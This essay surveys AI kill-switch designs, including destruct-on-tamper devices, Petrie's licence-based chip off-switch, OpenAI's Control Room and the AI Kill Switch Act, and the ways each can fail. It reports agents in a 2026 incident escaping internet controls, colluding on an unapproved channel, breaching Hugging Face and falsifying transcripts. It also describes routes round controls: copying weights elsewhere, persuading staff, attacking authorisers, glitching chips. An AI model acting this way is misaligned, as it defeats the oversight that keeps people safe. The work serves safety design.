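### A sealed room with explosives

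Michael Cohen has described a design that destroys itself automatically. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes an AI that works with a human operator in a sealed room. The AI tries to maximise the reward the operator gives it during a limited run, called an episode, and opening the door ends the episode. Nothing that happens outside afterwards can increase that reward, so the AI should have no reason to seek power outside the room.

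This reasoning holds only if neither objects nor information can leave the room before the door opens. In the discussion of his forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen sketched a room meant to guarantee that. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a vacuum, a concrete box, a second vacuum and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage (a conductive screen that blocks radio waves). The computer is in the wall of the inner concrete box, with its screen visible through the glass, and the operator types by reaching up to block laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the safeguard erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure. To leave, the operator blocks one particular beam, which ends the episode and disarms the explosives. Air then fills the vacuum layers and the doors unlock.

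Cohen can make the destruction automatic because his sensor has an unusually clear signal. The pressure should rise only during an authorised exit, after the explosives have been disarmed. A data centre with technicians, coolant and cables going in and out has no comparable signal. Even in Cohen's room, a leaking seal would look like an escape and set off the explosives with the operator inside.

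One commenter would not trust the room to hold a superintelligence, because the room's designers cannot rule out risks they don't know about. The computer, power supply, cooling and air supply might give the AI unexpected tools, and it might understand physics better than people do. Cohen replied that the power supply could go in the wall with the computer, ice on the floor could replace the cooling system, and an oxygen tank could replace ventilation. He conceded that a proof of security would hold only for known physics, but thought it very unlikely that a person or a computer with little energy available could send a signal in some undiscovered way.

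The commenter also argued that the box need not be perfect, since an AI could get its reward more easily by manipulating the operator than by escaping. Cohen disagreed, because in his design the AI lacks ambitions outside the room only if the room is secure. The rest of the design depends on that security, which the explosives help protect. If they fail, the AI may have a reason to seek power outside, and the design has no other layer to stop it.

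### Destruction as a threat

A safeguard that never fires could still be useful if it discouraged tampering. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy base much of their approach on this idea. They want a superintelligence to be "mortal" and "vulnerable", so that it obeys the law for fear of what people could do to it. They expect it to try to kill or bribe the people who control the kill switch, so they propose a dead man's switch, which fires unless someone regularly prevents it. It would also fire if anyone tampered with the kill switch.

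When triggered, the proposed switch would usually reset devices and remove the AI from memory. Physical destruction would be a last resort because people need their computers. Under the proposal, AI systems that cooperate could be rewarded with backups in protected shelters, which would let them survive a general shutdown.

Whether destruction deters better than an ordinary shutdown depends on how the system ranks the two. The earlier inequality for a booby-trapped switch treated them as equally bad. Suppose instead that running is worth 1 to the system, shutdown 0 and destruction −k. As before, d is the chance that the device catches interference, and g and f are the chances of a shutdown without interference and with undetected interference. Interference then pays only if

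d < (g − f) / (1 − f + k).

In the earlier example, where g was 95% and f was 10%, the device had to catch more than 94% of attempts. If k is 1 instead of 0, catching 45% is enough.

One reason k can be positive is that the system may expect a restart. If it assigns a 50% chance to running again after a shutdown, and no chance after destruction, k is exactly 1. The operators worry that someone will turn the machine back on, but that possibility also makes destruction a stronger threat.

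This works only if the system loses something it cares about when its hardware is destroyed. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy say that memory defines a superintelligence and that its processors matter comparatively little. A system with a copy elsewhere might therefore lose nothing it cares about, in which case k is zero. The shelters have a similar effect on any system that expects to have a backup in one.

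For some systems, k could even be negative. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes work by Martin and colleagues on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises its total expected reward and for which death has an implicit reward of zero. If all the agent's other rewards lie between −1 and 0, death is the best outcome available, and the agent may destroy itself once it works out how. A destruct-on-tamper safeguard would give it the means. Designers would therefore need to know how a system values its own destruction before using destruction as a threat. The shutdown tests on current models do not settle this, because a model that works around a shutdown to finish a task may value the task and not the chips.

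Wittkotter and Yampolskiy accept that deterrence alone is not enough. They knew of no software that had learned on its own to understand deterrence, and a system that doesn't understand a threat can't respond to it. A system that does understand it might try to disable the switch, acquire a counter-threat against humanity or move somewhere people cannot reach. They think the easiest option would be manipulating public opinion until people gave up the switch voluntarily.

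Deterrence is an argument for automatic firing over Guillotine's voting system. A threat works only if the target believes it will be carried out. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy worry that people who depend on an AI's services would hesitate to shut it down, and Guillotine's administrators might also hesitate before burning a data centre worth billions. An automatic device removes that hesitation, which the AI could otherwise exploit. But the more certain the device is to fire, the more likely a false alarm is to destroy the machine, so a designer who wants a credible threat has to accept that risk.

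Human tamperers are easier to deter, because they understand threats and usually want something specific. A thief who wants the weights gains nothing from a device that erases them. Burning the accelerators adds little to that deterrent unless the thief also wants them.

People could also misuse the threat of destruction. A commenter on *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* imagined a respected handler blackmailing an AI with "virtual-death" to make it do what he wanted, but thought this unlikely unless several people with access to the switch colluded. Under Guillotine's rules, three people would have to collude.

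## The case for disabling instead of destroying

Some designers would make a machine depend on continuing permission to run, so that nobody has to destroy it. When people stop renewing the permission, the machine stops. Tampering with the switch then gains nothing, because the switch also issues the permission. Supporters think this provides most of the protection of destruction, and a false alarm causes some downtime instead of destroying a hall full of accelerators.

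The idea extends the heartbeat used in factory safety systems. Someone can fake a simple heartbeat, just as they can bridge an emergency stop. They record the signal, cut the real line and play the recording to the machine. Cryptography can prevent this by making every signal different and impossible to forge without a secret key. An AI system also has no stop command to intercept, because people stop the machine by sending nothing.

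### Petrie's embedded off-switch

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) applies this principle to accelerators. Petrie proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into every chip. Each block controls an essential operation and disables it unless there has been recent authorisation. He chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in an unknown, shielded place with no internet connection.

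Each block gets its authorisation in four steps:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, for one use only. The chip's owner passes it to an authoriser, such as a regulator or a group of countries.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with a private key. The result is a licence that fits only that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key, which the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit. A public key can verify signatures but cannot produce them.
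4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Every operation uses up one unit, and when the allowance reaches zero the block stops working.

An old licence can't be reused because it matches only an old nonce. Petrie estimates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about 10⁻²⁵. Taking the chip apart doesn't help a forger either, because the private key was never on it.

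A block can control a very simple operation, such as sending data left if an address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. Without a licence, the block doesn't send the data, and the chip's calculations fail. The chip is undamaged and works again as soon as its blocks receive valid licences.

The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so anyone who restores power after a shutdown has a chip that cannot compute until the authoriser signs new licences. This addresses much of the worry about an employee quietly restarting the machine.

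Withholding licences without cutting the power is much slower. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't halt a data centre before someone can deliver new ones by satellite link or on a storage drive. A dangerous system could therefore keep running for days after the authoriser decided to stop it, so the off-switch would have to work alongside an ordinary power switch.

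Licensing also opens a channel out of an isolated data centre. Petrie estimates that collecting a chip's nonces requires sending out about 10 kilobytes of data, and he acknowledges that operators of sites with no outside connection may worry about leaks. An operator trying to contain an AI system would have to guard this channel too.

### Why thousands of blocks

If a chip had only one security block, a skilled attacker might use a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire a chip's circuits, to make that block always behave as if it had a licence. With thousands of blocks, the attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the logic they control. Petrie proposes putting the security transistors right beside that logic, so that every edit risks ruining the chip. He also notes that the most common ion beams are too coarse for the tiny features of current accelerators.

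Suppose an attacker has to edit 5,000 blocks, and each edit has a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip in working order. The chance that the chip survives all of them is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Cost is also an obstacle. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. That budget allows at most $100,000 per chip, or $20 per edit.

Attackers can also use a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance in the power supply that makes a circuit skip a check. Glitches are unreliable even against a single circuit, and here they would have to work on thousands of blocks. If the blocks run their checks at random times, one pulse won't make them all skip.

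The redundancy takes up little chip area. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

Extra copies of a block don't help if they all have the same flaw. For example, a quantum computer that could forge one signature could forge the rest. Petrie would therefore mix several kinds of block. Some would use cryptography based on a secret key shared with the authoriser, and others would count licences in permanent memory instead of relying on random numbers.

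One variant replaces cryptography with 10,000 secret bits shared by the block and the authoriser. Each nonce specifies 50 of these bits, which the licence must contain. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half the secret, so an eavesdropper who had recorded them all would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. At one guess per second, trying all 2²⁵ possibilities would take about a year.

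Petrie's paper presents a design but no prototype or simulation. Engineers have already published compact circuits for the main components, which check signatures and generate random numbers. Integrating them into an accelerator would require the manufacturer's cooperation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading chip designs might take one to four years, and that older chips might remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

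Firmware could bring a weaker version into use sooner. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that would make existing chips request occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. It would rely on those chips' existing protection, and a well-timed voltage glitch during start-up can make some of them accept unapproved firmware.

### Protecting the permission check

Petrie and Aarne's own proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, puts the permission check in a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors what an accelerator is doing. The processor can block work that breaks agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run, without damaging the hardware. Changing the rules requires approval from a set number of the parties involved.

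A secure enclosure protects the processor, and the right response to a breach depends on what the parties want to guarantee. If they only want to verify how a chip has been used, the enclosure only needs to show signs of tampering, because a cheat who wants to stay hidden will avoid leaving evidence. But an owner who doesn't mind getting caught could open the enclosure, disconnect the processor and use the accelerator freely. To guarantee future behaviour, Petrie and Aarne want a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can bypass the processor or extract its keys.

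That response is a destruct-on-tamper safeguard, although it protects a permission check instead of a stop button. The embedded off-switch can work without one because its blocks are part of the circuits the chip needs to work, so removing them ruins the chip. A separate processor, especially one added to an existing accelerator, is easier to detach. Anyone who prefers disabling to destroying therefore has to either wait for chips with the lock built in or protect an added lock with a permanent tamper response.

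A permanent response brings back the problem of false trips, which Petrie and Aarne's design requirements say should be rare. They also want the whole system to add little to the cost of a data centre. They roughly guess that developers would tolerate an increase of 1 to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with support at a high level. Replacing accelerators after false trips would have to come out of the same budget.

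### Control Room

OpenAI has applied the permission principle in software. Its *Control Room*, announced on 9 November 2026, describes a central system that tracks and stops the models running in the company's research infrastructure. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), a researcher's program registers its job with Control Room and receives an identification number linked to an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe. Whenever the program requests output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on GPUs. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue before the model responds.

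If a person or an automated monitor stops the job, Control Room refuses the next request. The researcher's program keeps running but gets no more output from the model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the check in the engines because research programs are scattered and change often, while the engines have fewer and more uniform paths through their code.

OpenAI says its models stop producing output at most 35 seconds after a stop instruction. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds*, the delay comes from caching, or storing recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. A stored permission is in effect a very short licence. Petrie's licences have to last for days because his chips might be anywhere, whereas OpenAI's engines are in constant contact with the service that authorises them. OpenAI says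 it is working to eliminate the delay.

The 35 seconds begin only once a person or a monitor has decided to stop the job. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to check an alert, which is about 50 times as long. OpenAI also estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors.

If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines deny every request until it recovers. An AI system that knocked out the service would therefore stop itself, along with the other jobs that depend on it. If the cause is a fault, OpenAI loses only working time. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language news report, says that the engines already worked this way for research on frontier models at the launch and that OpenAI planned to extend this to other research within days.

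The arrangement works only if the engines keep checking with Control Room. A system that could rewrite an engine, or start a copy of its weights on one that never contacted Control Room, would escape the check. The Insider reports that OpenAI constantly looks for models running outside the system. The danger is practical, because in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, partly by exploiting weaknesses in shared research infrastructure, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, or figures for how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have stopped a job.

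Control Room covers research. Models that serve the public run on separate, more centralised systems, which Raj says already have their own means of taking a model down. In TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, also calls for kill switches built into the hardware.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

In the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* would legally require companies to be able to disable powerful AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It would apply to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

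The draft bill that Lieu posted, dated 13 July, requires companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include sabotaging or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut a system down. Tampering could therefore trigger action under the bill, as it does in a destruct-on-tamper device, but officials would choose the response, which would have to be proportionate. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, rather than officials, would carry out the order.

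The draft bill does not require destruction. A company that receives an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of its operation. Officials could then check compliance by using those records or inspecting the site. A safeguard that erased the weights and telemetry when someone cut a wire might leave nothing to preserve, unless the company had copies elsewhere. A company that kept such copies could burn its accelerators and still meet this duty, but the bill gives it no reason to burn them.

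The bill relies on fines to discourage an early restart. Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. These fines work on managers who are losing money while a system is off, but they would not deter a thief or an AI system that had taken control of the equipment.

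The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill's definition excludes structured testing and that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. The breach began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, raises the broader objection that a mandate could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's standard and doing no more. Any required safeguard could have this effect, including a destructive one. On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

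### What destruction still adds

The two approaches differ most clearly in what happens after a machine has stopped. The table compares chips with embedded off-switches to a destruct-on-tamper safeguard that fires as intended.

| Event | If the machine needs permission | If the safeguard destroys the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Someone cuts the line that carries the permission or the stop signal | It stops when its allowance runs out | It stops at once, for good |
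| An employee restores power after a shutdown | It waits for new licences | It cannot start |
| Someone steals the signing keys or persuades the people who hold them | It runs again | It remains useless |
| Someone runs a copy of the weights elsewhere | The authoriser can stop it if those chips also need licences | The copy keeps running |
| A fault looks like tampering | The owner loses time | The owner loses the machine |

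Disabling is more effective than destroying against copies of the weights. A destruct device affects only the equipment it is attached to, but an authoriser that licensed every new accelerator could withhold permission from all of them, including those whose location was unknown. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular weights or tasks. The authoriser could then block one dangerous model while allowing the same chips to do other work.

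Destruction does better than disabling when the people or computers that grant permission are no longer trustworthy. Anyone with the private keys can sign unlimited licences, and the redundancy inside the chip doesn't help because every block receives a genuine signature. To counter this, Petrie proposes keeping the keys in hardware security modules, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can sign.

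Those parties couldn't examine each licence themselves. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. That is two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, so a computer would have to sign them under rules that people had set. An AI system trying to stay on might attack that computer or falsify the information it uses to decide. The AI wouldn't need to steal a key if it could get the authoriser's equipment to keep signing. The banking modules that leaked their keys in response to permitted commands had a similar weakness.

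The people who set the rules are also a target, and they have to keep refusing a restart for as long as the hardware exists. If requiring several signatures cut the monthly chance of a restart from 2%, as in the earlier example, to 0.5%, the chance over five years would still be 26% (1 − 0.995⁶⁰). At 0.1% a month, it would be about 6%. Whether the remaining risk justifies destroying the equipment depends on how much harm a restart could do. Guillotine's reversible levels leave the same kind of risk.

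Petrie's design could also make a shutdown permanent without damaging any chips. He lists deletion of the signing keys as an attack, because if every copy were gone, no one could license the chips again. The owner couldn't substitute new keys, because the public keys are part of the circuit. Operators could use deletion deliberately by withholding licences first, investigating, and deleting the keys for one batch of chips only if they decided that those chips should never run again. This resembles zeroization, except that the authoriser holds the secret and people choose when to erase it.

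Backups protect the keys against accidents and sabotage, but they also make it hard to be sure that every copy has been deleted. Somebody who had secretly copied a key beforehand could still sign licences, whereas destroying the accelerators would leave that person with no working chips from the batch to license.

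## The case that it is a weak last line of defence

A destruct-on-tamper safeguard can work as designed and still fail to stop a dangerous AI system. The system might never tamper with its shutdown circuit, it might already be running somewhere else, or someone might have talked the staff into disarming the device. These objections apply to the protection of any single switch, but they count most against a destructive device because its owner loses the most when it fires.

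### Harm that leaves the circuit alone

An AI system gains nothing by disabling a shutdown switch that nobody is going to press. If its operators have noticed nothing wrong, it can do harm through the network connections and software tools they gave it for its work, without tampering with the shutdown circuit.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real example of harm by such routes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during tests of their hacking ability, the company's models got round the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents (running copies of a model, each with its own task and tools)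 exchanged messages on a channel that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway.

A destruct-on-tamper safeguard on those servers' power controls would probably not have fired. The agents used software flaws, exposed login credentials and an improvised message board, none of which is part of a shutdown circuit. They were trying to get a passing score, and disabling an off-switch would not have given them one. They did tamper with the transcripts that people read to check on them, which a sensor on a power cable can't detect. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

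A defender of the safeguard can reply that it is meant to keep the off-switch working until people need it, and that detecting harm is a job for monitors. OpenAI's staff began containing the agents on 20 July, after linking them to the breach. That discovery would have been of little use if an AI system had already disabled the means of containment. The reply is sound, but it means the safeguard's value depends on how well people or monitors decide when to shut the system down.

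A designer could instead attach the trap to more of the system, such as the boundary between the test environment and the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed in late May, about six weeks before the breach, that agents were reaching the internet without permission. A destructive trigger on that boundary could have fired then and ruined research equipment because of a software flaw. A trigger that only cut the connection would have done little damage, and it might have led OpenAI to close the route before July.

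### Copies on other machines

Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, as Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out, so destroying one site would not stop them.

A system confined to one site might also send its weights elsewhere before it tampers with its shutdown circuit. A two-terabyte model would take 20 seconds to leave over an 800-gigabit-per-second link like those between accelerators. Over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second, it would take more than 18 days, which gives monitors a reasonable chance of noticing. Confinement to one site is therefore practical for a research model with few users, but much less so for a commercial model with customers all over the world, because the company needs fast connections and usually several sites.

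Encryption deals with the problem of copies better. If the only key is inside the guarded hardware, erasing that key disables every stored copy, wherever it is, and burning the accelerators adds nothing. But an AI system or a thief able to read the accelerators' memory could copy the decrypted weights. The company would also want a backup key, because losing the only one would mean losing the model.

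Keeping the weights secret may not be enough either. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to help protect algorithmic techniques as well as weights. Anyone who has the techniques, the data and enough computing power could train a similar model from scratch.

Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, describes another kind of copy in a September 2026 USA Today article. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. Nguyen says a harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code and can run almost anywhere. If one company's model stops responding, the harness can send its requests to another company's model. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop such an agent.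 The substitute model might refuse the task, though, and his argument is weaker when the danger comes from one unusually capable model than when it comes from harmful instructions in the harness.

### A worked example

The effects of copies and unguarded routes multiply. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all copies of a dangerous system are on the guarded site, a 30% chance that the system disturbs the shutdown circuit, and a 99% chance that the device fires if it does. The device then stops the system in

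0.5 × 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.1485,

or about 15% of cases. All three numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which matter most:

| Change | Share of cases in which the device stops the system |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| The device always fires | 15.0% |
| The device fires only 80% of the time | 12.0% |
| All copies are certain to be on site | 29.7% |
| The system disturbs the circuit in 60% of cases | 29.7% |

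Making the device perfect would raise its success rate by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Keeping every copy of the AI on site would double that rate, so an engineer with these figures should work on confinement before improving the sensors.

The multiplication assumes that a system with copies elsewhere is as likely to disturb the circuit as one without. That may be wrong, because a system with nowhere else to run has more to lose from a shutdown. If systems confined to the site disturb the circuit 50% of the time and systems with copies elsewhere do so only 10% of the time, the average is still 30%, but the device succeeds in about 25% of cases. The two figures could also be reversed, if only the more capable systems can either escape or reach the circuit. The device would then succeed in about 5% of cases.

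Even the 15% figure overstates the benefit of destruction, because where a fail-safe stop would have halted the machine anyway, destruction only prevents a restart. If the chance of a restart is 5%, as assumed earlier for Guillotine's offline level, preventing one matters in less than 1% of all cases.

However, the calculation leaves out deterrence. If the device deters some systems from tampering with the circuit, the 30% falls and the device fires less often, but the off-switch is safer than before. Those systems may still do harm in other ways, and stopping them depends on people noticing in time.

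### When the system has already spread

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades AI loss-of-control incidents by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Destroying a site interrupts the harm while the system depends on that site, but once the system has spread, there may be no single place to attack.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about a dangerous AI that had spread across the world's computers. Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, excludes local measures such as cutting power to data centres. The study therefore does not test destruct-on-tamper safeguards, but it shows what options would remain if they and every other local measure failed.

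One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. The pulse would peak at 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long, which could destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike. The pulses might also wreck the power grids and computers that people would need to fight the AI.

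Shutting down the internet looks less destructive, but nobody controls the internet from one place. Twelve organisations, nine based in the United States, operate the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If all 13 stopped, stored copies of their records would keep most lookups working for up to a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 submarine cables, some still planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it from every machine without using the internet to organise the work.

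Vermeer also considers fighting the rogue AI with other AI. Programs he calls "digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue system and delete it. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls them highly speculative. A hunter/killer might need so much independence to win that it could itself be hard to control.

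Vermeer thinks none of the three options is reliable and concludes that planning in advance and preventing the crisis matter most. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports similar doubts from four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants acted as senior US security officials during a worldwide cyberattack. Participants thought it might be "nearly impossible" to respond effectively if rogue AI agents were responsible, because the agents had spread so widely. They also favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they would first have had to identify the attacker.

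RAND's findings are a reason not to rely on any local device, but they are also a reason to have one. If so little works after a system has spread, even a modest chance of stopping it beforehand is valuable. The same argument supports every other measure that acts before the system spreads, and several of these, such as limits on outgoing connections, cost much less than a data centre.

### Talking people into disarming it

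Technicians need some way to disarm the safeguard for repairs, and an AI system could persuade them to use it. In 2024, Hastings-Woodhouse noted that OpenAI had rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion, the second of four levels. A model at the highest level could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI therefore already counted persuasion as a danger, though o1's rating is little guide to present systems because the company has since released far more capable models.

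People might resist shutting down an AI even if it doesn't try to persuade them. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* points out that people who depend on a system for their income or comfort have a reason to oppose shutting it down, and predicts that emotional attachment to AI systems will create perhaps as much of this pressure as economic dependence. Companies have similar incentives. Vermeer told USA Today that a switch for one building could be "trivially easy" to make, but that using it would stop all the other work there and expose the company to legal claims and angry customers. He says it might never be rational for operators to use the switch if they are not liable for the damage when they fail to use it.

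An automatic device avoids hesitation in a crisis, but people still decide whether to install it, keep it charged and rearm it after maintenance. An AI system could influence those decisions months before anyone became suspicious of it, perhaps by producing an accurate report on the cost of false trips.

The guard switches on factory machines suggest a partial remedy. A designer could make it possible to disarm the safeguard only when the accelerators have no power, and stop them from starting again until it is armed. A technician whom the AI had persuaded to disarm the safeguard would then have to switch the AI off first, and could not restart it on that machine without the protection. Requiring several people to approve the work would make persuasion harder. These measures don't help if somebody moves the model to an unprotected machine, because that doesn't involve tampering with anything.

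### Acting too late

A last line of defence is meant to act after the others have failed, when the harm may already be done. In the Hugging Face incident, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July. A device that destroyed every server involved as soon as staff noticed would still have acted six days after the peak ended.

Staff also had an earlier chance to intervene. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and they traced the activity to a run of the same hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way onto the internet. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

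Using a safeguard early would avoid much of this delay, but early evidence is usually weak, and weaker evidence makes destruction harder to justify. On 27 June, staff who thought the run could continue would have been very unlikely to agree to burn the servers. They might have agreed to pause for a few hours, which would have done little harm if the pause proved unnecessary. The benefit of acting early therefore favours a reversible switch over a destructive device.

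*Can't we just unplug it?* describes how people can be too late, either because the system's power grows too fast for them to react or because they fail to notice the growth. Better foresight or faster reactions can compensate for a lack of the other. A tamper response that takes a millisecond speeds up the reaction once something has disturbed the circuit, but it doesn't help anyone notice the danger sooner.

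Late destruction could still give people time to act. Suppose losing its main site forces a system onto scattered, weaker machines for six months, and people have a 10% chance each month of finding a way to remove it. Their chance of success before it recovers is 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). These figures are also invented. The delay is useless if the developer spends it rebuilding the same system.

Destruction also takes computing power away from the defenders. Vermeer thinks a hunter/killer AI might have an advantage because it could use whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal computing power from scattered devices. But the hunter/killer AI couldn't use accelerators that a safeguard had burned. If the operators had disconnected or locked the accelerators instead, they might be able to check them and put them to work, provided the lock had held.

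### An AI that wants to set off the tripwire

Destroying the hardware also does not change the aims of any other copy of the system, and a developer who trains a new model in the same way may get the same behaviour. OpenAI notes that the research agents that found a new way to exchange messages on 8 July had been trained while the earlier message board and internet access existed. Repairing the infrastructure did not remove anything the model had learned from them.

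A safeguard on a switch is not meant to change an AI's aims, so it has to withstand a system that may be looking for a way around it. Developers can work on the AI's aims as well as the safeguard. Conitzer proposes removing the conflict between those aims and shutdown by giving the AI the primary goal of being shut down and a secondary goal of being helpful. A system too weak to reach its off-switch would pursue the secondary goal and do its work, while a dangerously capable one would switch itself off. He compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

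In his design, the AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are enclosures that limit what a program can reach, and communicates with people through a narrow channel such as text messages. The designers make the inner sandbox weak so that any AI with worrying abilities can get out of it. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button, probably a virtual one, sits just outside the inner sandbox. The outer sandbox surrounds both and is as strong as the designers can make it. They tell the AI that the button exists and that breaking out of the outer sandbox is not an acceptable way of shutting down.

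Each dangerous ability needs its own way out of the inner sandbox. If the designers worry that the AI might gain unrestricted access to the web, they can publish a web page that opens the inner sandbox, or shuts the AI down directly, as soon as anyone visits it, and give the AI the address. Once the AI can get onto the web, or can persuade a person to visit the page for it, using the page is the quickest way to its primary goal. For manipulation, Conitzer suggests puzzles about what other people think and intend, which should be easier than manipulating the staff. If the Hugging Face agents had had this goal and known of such a page, they could have ended their own runs once they reached the internet, before the attack.

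This tripwire would act earlier than a trap on a power cable and would cover more routes, but Conitzer himself raises many objections to it. The designers may not foresee every dangerous ability. If they make the inner sandbox too strong, an AI could manipulate people through the text channel while still unable to reach the button. It might also shut itself down in a terrible way, such as by blowing up the world, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. If its goal is only to press the button, it might find a way to press it and keep running, then gather resources to make sure the press counted. Conitzer therefore suggests giving it the goal of shutting down by pressing the button.

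The AI may also fail to pursue the goal as its designers intended. An AI trained to complete every task might postpone its shutdown to finish secondary tasks, and change a great deal in the world in the process. Training might also produce a system that acts in tests as if it wants to be shut down but behaves differently elsewhere. An AI that follows some theories of rational choice would even help other AI systems shut down first, because its choice to help would be evidence that similar systems would help it.

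Conitzer also objects that developers who lose a useful system might keep strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again until they build something that breaks through the outer one. Or the AI might work for years, until society depends on it, and then reach the button. He would reduce this second danger with puzzles that an AI solves either immediately or never. The AI might also waste effort trying to escape, though he expects that designers could make it give up after a short while.

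To show what the idea depends on, he sketches a proof. Describe every AI by a list of scores for its abilities, and let c be any dangerous list. Conitzer assumes that there is another list, a, with every score lower than in c, such that:

1. Any AI with the abilities in a, or greater ones, can get out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers will test an AI with abilities b, between a and c, before trying anything stronger.
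3. That AI will immediately get out and press the button.
4. The developers will then stop building stronger AI.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody builds an AI with abilities c, because work stops after an AI with abilities b is built and shut down. Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong". The second fails if abilities jump straight from harmless to dangerous, and the fourth fails if a company decides that one shutdown is not enough reason to stop.

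Such an AI would have a reason to set off a destruct-on-tamper safeguard and ruin the hardware, so the safeguard would make a bad shutdown button for it. Conitzer thinks it might make sense to continue after a shutdown if people first studied what had happened and learned enough to be comfortable doing so. They would have less to study if the machine had been destroyed.

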